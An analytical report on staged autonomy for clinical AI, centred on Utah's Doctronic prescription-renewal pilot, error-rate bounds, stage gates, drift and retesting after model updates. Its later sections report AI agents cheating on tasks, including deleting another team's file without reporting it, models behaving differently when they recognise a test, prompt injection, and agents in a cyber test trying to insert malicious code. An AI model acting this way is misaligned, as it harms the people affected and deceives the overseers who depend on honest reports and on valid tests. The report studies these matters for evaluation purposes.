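The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* describes how the software renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks the patient why they take the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

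The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. It works from a fixed list of about 190 drugs, which excludes injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The original list included some drugs with serious risks, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

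### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Benchmarks the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

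Published accounts disagree about these numbers. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two. The table follows the agreement, which all the parties signed in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". Under the agreement, the count is 250 patients in total, and physicians review every decision in phase two. The state can amend these terms in writing, but its April 2026 description of phase two is consistent with them.

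The agreement names benchmarks but sets no scores that the company must reach to enter phase two. An 80% rate of agreement with physicians might be enough, or 99% might be required. None of the benchmarks measures patients' health, though the company must report any harm it learns of.

In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among Utah's pilots on 9 October. The agreement ran for twelve months from signing, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past late October. The agreement allows an extension of up to a year. Public reports do not make clear whether the state granted one or has let the pilot enter phase two.

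### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, they said, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for years.

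The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. It also says that the software asks about the matters the board listed, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. This is a good defence of phase one, in which the software decides nothing alone. For phase three, when at least 90% of renewals will go unchecked, the state relies on evidence from the earlier phases, so the dispute depends on how much those phases can show.

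Two weeks later, the state conceded part of the board's argument. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that dispensing records lack laboratory results, new diagnoses and doctors' notes, and that this information matters most in long-term illness, the kind the pilot treats. It recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical record or take a free video appointment, but let them decline both. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

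The memorandum also argues that full records would add little safety, because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it then proposes recent blood tests for patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or chlorthalidone (a common blood pressure drug), which are all on the list. Its comparison with existing practice is more persuasive. Busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. An AI system could miss some problems and still do no worse than existing practice, but the pilot has no comparison group to test this.

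According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, the state later removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements for medical records and arranged for outsiders to validate the reported data. The state also clarified liability. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

### The first five months

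The state has published results from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests, although the real sample was much smaller.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
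| **Software passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician judged this appropriate | 193 |
| Physician judged this too cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the physician wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In all, 97% of the recommendations were approved by at least one of the two physicians.

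The 97% figure is generous because second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If they had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved 86% of the software's recommendations. The 91% figure is the better summary, though a request for a blood test does not mean that the renewal was dangerous. Doctronic also classified the disagreements for the state by risk, and in the early reports it rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate".

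Physicians judged 69% of the software's escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious. The state welcomed the excess caution in a new system. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might spare up to 87 patients per 1,000 a wait for a physician, but the software could also approve requests from some of the 193 patients it had correctly escalated.

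Before the launch, Doctronic had reported much higher agreement in its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, where the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), this study convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and it also impressed the state.

The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different tasks, so the fall between them does not show that the software got worse. Urgent care deals mostly with new, short-term complaints, while a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed since the last prescription. The first study also used a loose standard, since plans could match even when the diagnoses did not. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so this happened in at least 18% of them. It can happen when several minor illnesses have the same treatment.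 The urgent-care study was therefore weak evidence about renewals, just as validating a rule in one kind of clinic is weak evidence about another. The agreement did not require a silent trial on renewals before the launch.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose a patient who takes apixaban went into hospital last month with failing kidneys. The dose may now be too high, but the patient does not mention the illness and the dispensing record does not show it. The software recommends renewal, and a physician reads the information it gathered, sees nothing wrong and approves. The pilot would count this as agreement, even though the dose could cause the patient to bleed.

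Physicians in the pilot judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected, so they were poorly placed to notice what it had missed. In the Nigerian study, physicians who had examined the patients found far more errors than those who read only the notes. Some of Doctronic's reviewers asked for more information, which suggests that they sometimes noticed a gap, but a reviewer can't request a hospital letter without a reason to suspect that it exists.

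Disagreement isn't proof of an error either. In the urgent-care study, expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases where it differed from the clinician's. According to the state's slides, physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about ordinary cases, but equally frequent disagreements can have very different consequences. Patients lose a little time if one physician orders more blood tests than another, but a patient could be seriously harmed if the software renews a drug that a specialist has stopped.

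Reviewers may also defer to the software because they see a finished recommendation, most recommendations are sound, and approving one is easier than explaining an objection. The physicians in the five-month results also worked with Doctronic, which gains if the pilot advances. They questioned 9% of renewals, but we can't tell from that figure what share of the real errors they caught. The state could estimate that share by secretly including 50 realistic cases with known errors among those they review. If reviewers caught only 25, they would probably be missing about half of similar errors in real cases.

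### What each phase can show

Suppose a proportion *p* of renewals contain a serious error, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Cases reviewed with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors still possible per 100,000 renewals |
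|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Phase one can therefore reveal common faults, such as misread labels or ignored drug interactions, but it cannot show that serious errors are rare. Even if there were no errors in phases one and two, the true rate could still be one serious error in about 400 renewals.

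These bounds assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the bounds double. Some patients renew several drugs, so 250 patients will produce more than 250 cases. Those cases are not all independent, because a single missed diagnosis can affect all of one patient's renewals. Adding the two phases also assumes that the software stays the same. If the company makes it less cautious after phase one, the new version needs its own count.

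The bounds are much weaker for individual kinds of drug. The agreement lists about nine classes, so 250 patients spread evenly among them would give about 28 per class. With no serious errors in 28 cases, the upper bound is about 10%. Blood thinners make up only a few of the drugs on the list, so phase one could end with very little evidence about them. Reviewing 250 prescriptions per class, as MedBound Times described, would have been a better design.

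In phase two, patients can receive renewals that no physician has approved, so it is the first phase in which anyone could learn what happens to patients when the software acts alone. But physicians who review the same information afterwards will miss the same hidden problems. Someone would have to contact the patients or check hospital records, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renew in the usual way.

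After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. This is weaker evidence of safety than a search for incidents would provide, because a patient who has a stroke may never connect it with a prescription renewal. The office also acknowledged that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

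Rare errors would take a long time to detect in phase three. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, 10,000 renewals will contain about ten. A 10% sample would include one on average, but would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. With a 5% sample, that chance rises to about 60%. A 10% sample would have to be drawn from about 30,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of including at least one serious error, and by then about 30 patients will have been exposed to one.

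### Other plans for staged autonomy

Utah has since approved a second kind of prescribing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions alone and physicians review them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

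By the rule of three, 100 clean cases would leave an upper bound of 3%, and 600 would leave 0.5%. Those bounds are looser than Doctronic's, although starting a treatment usually requires more judgement than continuing one. Lower stakes could justify the difference, since an unsuitable acne cream is much less dangerous than the wrong dose of a blood thinner. The contract is stricter in other ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its software's outputs and allows outside auditors vetted by the state to receive data.

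The state is also considering longer-term models. One resembles medical licensing, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The comparison is useful for supervision but misleading about the scale of mistakes, because a new doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a fault in widely used software can affect every similar patient at once. Another model would require evidence from structured trials, which could supply the comparison group that the current pilots lack.

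A draft law published in November 2026 would classify clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts before review under an approved protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. (Reilly and Evans use "directive" differently, for a rule that only recommends action.) For review to be meaningful, a provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Reviewing a 5% sample afterwards would not qualify, so Doctronic's third phase would probably be classed as integrated autonomous.

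### How to build a stage gate

The developer and the regulator should agree on a numerical threshold for each stage gate before they see any results, and they should base it on how much harm they can tolerate. If they can tolerate one serious error in 1,000 renewals, the gate could require no serious errors in 3,000 reviewed cases. But software with a true rate of one in 3,000, a third of the tolerable rate, would fail that gate about 63% of the time. The gate could instead allow one error in about 4,750 cases, or two in about 6,300, and still give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The tolerable rate should be no higher than the rate under current care, so somebody has to measure how often physicians make such errors.

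For very rare harms, reviewing the required number of cases may be impractical. Reviewing 30,000 renewals at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. In that case, a developer can limit the damage from any one error. The state's memorandum proposed this for blood thinners, with a first supply of only 30 days and a physician visit at about day 90. An agent that pays invoices could have a low payment limit and a delay during which someone can cancel a payment.

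The people who judge the cases should not work for the developer, and they should decide what they would do before seeing the system's recommendation. Some of them also need better information than the system had. In Utah, an independent physician could call a random sample of patients and obtain their full medical records. This would cost more per case than reading the software's summary, but a few hundred of these checks could reveal missing information that thousands of ordinary reviews would not.

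Reviewers should sample cases at random within each level of risk, and sample more heavily where errors would do most harm. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 prescription renewals are for blood thinners, and that 1% of those contain a serious error, compared with 0.05% of the others. A uniform 10% sample would include about one of the roughly ten serious errors. If reviewers instead used the same 1,000 checks on every blood thinner renewal and 500 of the others, they would expect to include about five. To estimate the overall error rate, they would then have to count each of those 500 other renewals 19 times, because they checked only one in 19. They should keep checking the ordinary cases, because the developer may be wrong about which ones are safe.

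A stopping rule sets in advance which results will halt the system. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement does not specify how many errors would require the state to end it. Officials would have to decide after an incident, when the company has customers and both sides have reputations to protect. A rule could stop the system after three serious errors in a block of 1,000 reviewed cases. This would halt the system about 8% of the time if the true error rate were one in 1,000, the tolerable rate, and about 88% of the time if it were five times higher. A death or serious injury that the system probably caused should halt it immediately, regardless of the number of errors.

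After a stop, the system can return to an earlier phase, in which a person approves every action, while the developer finds the cause. Doctronic's agreement describes only moves to later phases. Returning to an earlier phase also requires enough people to review the system's actions. At 10,000 renewals a month and five minutes each, full review would need about five full-time physicians. If the company no longer employs them, it can return to phase one only by turning patients away, and will be under pressure not to return at all.

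Each task needs its own gate, because success at one is weak evidence about another. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that its system is safe. Thousands of good renewals of blood pressure tablets would not show that the system can safely renew injectable drugs. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher cited by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. A regulator can prevent this by granting authority for a specific action, patient group and list of drugs, and requiring any addition to start in the phase in which a physician approves every case.

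## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

A system that passed every test can still become less accurate while its formula stays the same. By the end of a decade of use, the heart surgery model EuroSCORE was predicting 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) cites evidence of a similar decline in accuracy in models for intensive care patients.

Zhou distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. A hospital has data drift when it begins to admit older patients, and concept drift when a new drug halves deaths among patients with the same findings. Records can also change even though the patients have not. For example, American hospitals adopted a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, and a new laboratory analyser may give slightly higher readings for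 the same blood.

When a rule's predictions get worse, staff should find the cause before they change the rule. If a laboratory has started sending a result in different units, they should convert the units. Refitting the rule to the unconverted results would hide the fault, and the predictions would go wrong again as soon as someone corrected it.

### Updating a rule

When the patients or their treatment really have changed, researchers can update the rule. The table lists the methods from least to most invasive.

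| Method | What researchers change | Effect on the ranking of patients | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the baseline risk | The constant | None | A few hundred recent patients, if the outcome is common |
| Rescale | The constant, and one multiplier applied to all the weights | None | Often a thousand patients or more |
| Re-estimate | Every weight separately | May change | Enough for a new derivation |
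| Replace | The predictors or the type of model | May change | A new derivation and all the later tests |

The rule for nausea after surgery illustrates the first method. Its constant is −2.28. (Cowley and colleagues print the number as positive, but that would give a 91% risk to a patient with none of the four risk factors.) Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of four kinds of patient. The rule predicts that 45% of them will have nausea, but after the hospital changes its anaesthetic only 30% do. To bring the average prediction down to 30%, researchers lower the constant to −3.11, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of nausea by 0.44.

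| Patient | Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No risk factors | 9% | 4% |
| Non-smoker receiving opioids | 31% | 17% |
| Female non-smoker receiving opioids | 62% | 42% |
| All four risk factors | 76% | 58% |
| Average | 45% | 30% |

The AUC stays the same, but some treatment decisions change. If anaesthetists give a preventive drug at a predicted risk of 20% or more, patients in the second row no longer receive it. With 200 recent patients, an observed rate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%, which is precise enough for a rough correction.

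Rescaling helps when predictions are too extreme, a common result of overfitting. Halving a patient's total score, for example, turns a predicted risk of 88% into 73% and one of 12% into 27%. The multiplier is harder to estimate than the constant. In the nausea example, it could be estimated only to within about 0.35 with 200 patients, and to within about 0.16 with 1,000.

Re-estimating every weight discards what the original data showed. By the usual rule of thumb, the nausea rule's four predictors need at least 40 cases of nausea, but weights based on 40 cases could easily be worse than the old ones. Researchers should therefore start by updating only the constant, and change more only if doing so clearly improves predictions for patients whose data were not used in the update. Cowley and colleagues also advise considering another external validation of any updated rule.

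Developers can apply the first two corrections to any AI system that produces a risk score by adjusting its output, but a language model that gives written advice has no constant to correct. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* lists quick changes to the prompt, adaptation to a new domain and scheduled retraining as remedies for drift in agents. Even a one-line prompt edit needs a test, because developers can't calculate its effect in advance as they can when they change a constant.

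### When predictions change the outcomes

The correction in the nausea example is right only if the new anaesthetic caused the fall in nausea. Suppose instead that it fell because anaesthetists gave preventive drugs to the patients the rule identified. The corrected rule would put some of those patients below the threshold, anaesthetists would stop treating them, and the nausea would return.

When a warning leads staff to prevent an emergency, it can look like a false alarm in the records. Imagine that a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 emergencies. The hospital's records now show ten correct warnings and 90 apparent false alarms, although only 60 of the alarms were actually false. A manager who looked only at those records might switch off a system that had helped prevent 30 emergencies.

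A harmful prediction can also be self-fulfilling. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without ECMO, more of these patients die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, nobody finds out, because none of them receive it.

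Acting on a prediction can prevent us from learning whether it was correct, even when it does not change who dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes cases where acting on a prediction changes only how the predicted outcome happens. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death is not evidence that the prediction was correct, even though it was.

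*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it builds an accurate model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit. The numbers below are invented to fit that example.

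| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model looks better because the gap between the two groups has widened. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that this can happen without unusually large treatment effects.

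They also worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

| Earlier practice | Policy based on the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
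| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely fit this table, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and the case mix may change at the same time. The table still shows that an alarm triggered by any fall in AUC could lead a hospital to withdraw a useful model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the low AUC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan might partly reflect successful treatment. That is possible, but the different definitions of sepsis already explain much of the gap.

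A second theorem concerns calibration. If a model's predictions match outcomes both before and after its introduction, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients whose outcomes treatment could not affect. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to van Amsterdam and colleagues' conclusion, because sparing people an ineffective treatment is a benefit. If the hospital in their example had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have matched the predictions and those patients would have avoided the side effects. The theorem also does not count against the Ottawa ankle rules, since an X-ray cannot change whether a bone is already broken.

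Calibration is therefore informative only alongside a record of what staff did. In the invented example, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours fell to 20%, half the predicted rate, just after the hospital stopped treating them. Tracking treatment and survival in each group would have revealed this harm, which was not visible in the AUC.

### Keeping a comparison group

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Both approaches use existing records, but doctors may have treated those patients because they saw a hopeful sign that isn't in the record. Cases that predictions haven't influenced also become rarer as more hospitals adopt the system.

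A more reliable remedy is to care for a randomly chosen group without the system. Outcomes in that group show what happens without the predictions, so researchers can use them to correct the baseline risk and to check that the system still helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial.

A larger comparison group makes a benefit easier to detect but withholds the system from more patients. Suppose a system covers 20,000 patients a year and reduces complications from 10% to 8%. If the hospital randomly assigns 5% of patients to care without the system, it has only about an even chance of detecting the benefit in a year. Assigning 10% raises that chance to about 80%, but about 40 of those 2,000 patients will have a complication that the system would have prevented. These figures assume that the system does not affect the care of patients in the comparison group.

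A hospital can most easily justify withholding the system's help from randomly chosen patients while the benefit is uncertain. Once a trial has shown a clear benefit, the hospital could randomise only patients close to the decision threshold, for whom the harms and benefits of acting are nearly equal. This would not show whether the system still helps people at very high risk, so the hospital would have to rely on weaker before-and-after evidence for them. When a model is used to withhold treatment, the comparison group is instead made up of randomly chosen patients whom doctors consider for treatment despite a poor prediction. For an AI agent, the comparison group is cases randomly assigned to a person.

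Researchers can also build a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. This avoids confusing low risk with successful treatment, but it requires data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### Why evidence does not pass to a new version

Developers also replace AI systems with newer versions. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released newer models by the time the results appeared in 2026. The Swedish breast screening trial began enrolment in 2021, and its final results were published in 2026. By the time a buyer has evidence about patients' outcomes, the version tested may no longer be on sale.

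There is good reason to doubt that old evidence still applies if a vendor argues that it does because a newer model is better. The reason is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

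| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the OpenAI and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker, for the two Claude models from Faisal, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Cheating rates differ almost eightfold among Google's models. Even within the Gemini 4 family, a hospital that tested an agent on Neon and then switched to Hydrogen would be using a model that cheated more than twice as often.

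Neon and Hydrogen are sister models, so the two Claude models are a better test of what happens when a new model replaces an old one. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 and cheated far less. The confidence interval for its cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, well below the older model's rate, although that rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the new model also did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about tracking and surveillance. A developer can't assume that a new model that does better on one test will also do better on the test that matters for the developer's own use.

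Successive models sometimes behave alike. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating rates on cybersecurity tasks of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, chance could explain those differences. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. Showing that the rates were similar still required testing each model.

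The differences between models matter more here than the exact rates. None of these figures predicts how often an agent would cheat in a hospital, and Gray Swan's scenarios are not medical. The company pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

An update can introduce new errors even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, but only 25 of those cases are the same. The new version then makes 25 errors that the old one did not, and staff who have learned where the old version fails will not expect them.

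### Freezing, planned changes and continuous trials

The simplest way to keep the evidence relevant is to freeze the model version. The trial results then still apply to the system in use, and any change in accuracy must come from patients, staff or data. But the developer cannot fix faults without ending the freeze, and a company that runs the model on its own servers may retire it. A hospital therefore needs a contract that keeps the exact version available during the trial and for a useful period afterwards. Freezing is easiest with a model whose weights the hospital can download. According to Faisal, however, the four downloadable models in Gray Swan's cheating test had cheating rates between 16.6% and 44.1%, so a version that is easy to freeze may not be safe to keep.

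The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies for authorisation, describing future updates and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those updates without applying again each time. This works well for predictable changes, such as retraining a model that reads scans on images from a new machine. A plan is much less convincing when the update replaces one general-purpose language model with another, because the manufacturer can't say in advance which behaviours will change.

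Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's principles for these plans because the monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance. An update could pass this monitoring and still harm patients, as in the radiotherapy example. A better plan would also set limits on changes in treatment and on outcomes in important groups of patients. Buyers should ask for the plan and a dated list of every update made under it, because they can learn little about the version they are using from the label "authorised" alone.

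Dynamic deployment would combine use and testing in one continuous trial. Developers could update the system while investigators kept measuring how it affected care. This fits the pace of AI development better than a single trial of a frozen version, and it would detect drift that a completed trial would miss.

When a trial spans several versions of a system, it is hard to tell which version caused the result. If 12,000 patients pass through a trial during which the developer releases six versions, each version has only about 2,000 patients, and good results from five versions could hide harm from the sixth. But if each version is tested separately, six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The trial therefore needs statistical rules that allow for repeated testing. It also needs a comparison group without the system throughout,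 and each major version should run alongside its predecessor in randomly chosen patients before replacing it.

For high-stakes uses, a frozen version is the best starting point, with small updates made under a written plan. A continuous trial makes sense for a health system with enough patients to evaluate each major version. A hospital with a few hundred eligible patients a year would have to join others to run one.

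### Which changes should trigger which tests

Repeating every test after every edit would make updates impractical, but without any retesting the hospital would be relying on evidence about a different system. The table lists a proposed minimum set of tests for each kind of change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| No deliberate change | Regular checks of inputs, calibration, treatment and outcomes, with a comparison group where possible |
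| New laboratory equipment, diagnosis codes or record software | A check of the data feed and a short silent trial |
| Correction of the baseline risk | Calibration and net benefit on later patients |
| New decision threshold | Net benefit on recent cases, and a check that staff can handle the new number of alerts |
| Edited prompt or new reference documents | Old and new versions on the same past cases, then on fresh ones |
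| New model version | Local validation, safety tests and a silent trial, followed for an agent by a period in which a person approves every action |
| New group of patients or users | External validation in that group |
| New display or different advice to staff | A study of what staff do with the output |
| New tool, permission or task for an agent | Every stage gate for that action |

Whether a new model version needs a new outcome trial depends on how many decisions it would change. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent cases and count the cases where the recommended actions differ. If they differ in 100 cases, or 1%, switching versions can change the rate of bad outcomes by at most one percentage point, provided staff respond to the two versions in the same way. Experts can then examine all 100 cases without knowing which version made which recommendation.

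Even a rise of one percentage point in treatment failures may be too much. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the Kenyan trial, so one more point would increase failures by half. If the experts find most of the 100 changes trivial or clearly better, the old trial remains good evidence. But the developer needs a new randomised comparison if many of the changes affect serious decisions and the experts disagree about them.

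This shortcut is much less useful for an agent that takes many steps, because one different action can alter everything that follows. After a version change, agents therefore need simulated runs of whole tasks and closer supervision, even when the new version's first actions nearly always match the old version's. The vendor must announce every change before it takes effect. If a hospital discovers an unannounced change, it should return the agent to the phase in which a person approves each action until the tests in the table are complete.

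## Which parts of the pipeline AI developers should adopt

Medical researchers built the pipeline for short, fixed formulas that a doctor can use or ignore. Many of its practices suit any system that affects decisions, but a few work only for short formulas or need a human user.

| Practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down the intended use first | Adopt | Without it, testers cannot tell which outputs are failures |
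| Setting the decision threshold from the harm of each error | Adopt | The calculation depends on actions and their consequences, not on the kind of software |
| Comparing the tool with current practice on the same cases | Adopt | An error rate alone doesn't show an improvement |
| External validation on consecutive cases | Adopt | Developers tune systems on benchmarks, much as researchers fit rules to derivation data |
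| Impact study with a concurrent comparison group | Adopt for serious decisions | Accurate rules and highly rated AI advice have both failed to improve outcomes |
| Silent trial | Adapt | It tests only an agent's first action, so developers must add simulation and replay |
| Freezing the tool | Adapt | Companies replace models quickly, so the amount of retesting should depend on how many decisions change |
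| Levels of evidence that each carry a permission | Adapt | The medical scale ends with a clinician using the tool, and agents need further levels |
| Correcting the baseline risk | Adapt | It works for risk scores, but written advice has no constant to correct |
| Ten outcome events per predictor | Leave | A language model has no short list of predictors to count |
| Publishing the complete formula | Leave | Nobody could work out a large model's output by hand, so testers need access to the exact version instead |
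| Relying on the user to catch mistakes | Leave | Health workers in Nigeria accepted good and bad suggestions at almost the same rate |
| Estimating every harm by counting cases | Leave for catastrophes | They are too rare, and even one is too many |

A developer who follows a published checklist may still miss some of the practices marked "adopt". *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviews 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI, most of them intended for research. Only 11.4% required validation that matched the intended use, and 24.4% covered human oversight.

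### Where AI systems differ from rules

The Ottawa ankle rules support one decision, using a handful of findings. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, interpret a blood test or order a drug from whatever a user types, and no study could validate it for every use. Developers should therefore validate one configuration of the model for a specific task and group of users. A hospital with six uses for the same model needs six validations, although they can share some of the work.

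Xu and colleagues warn that two components validated separately may be incompatible if they were built for different patients, time windows or outcomes. Suppose one component estimates a patient's ten-year risk of fracture, and the next treats that number as a five-year risk. Each could pass its own tests, but together they would recommend drugs for too many people.

Open-ended inputs also allow deliberate manipulation. Zhou describes prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that cause a language model to ignore its own. Past records are a poor guide to how often this will happen, because once one person finds a wording that works, others can copy it. Developers should have testers try to break the system and should limit the damage a manipulated system could do.

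A clinical prediction rule gives the same answer whether or not anyone is testing it. But Britain's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that some AI models produce text identifying a situation as a test, so a model's behaviour in an obvious test may differ from its behaviour at work. Silent trials help because they use real cases, and random checks of ordinary work also help.

Testing a prediction rule on stored records cannot hurt anyone, but an AI agent can do damage while it is being tested. Anthropic found that its Claude models had been connected to the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests, although their instructions described an offline simulation. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents in a British government test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Developers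 should check that the test environment is sealed before starting an agent in it.

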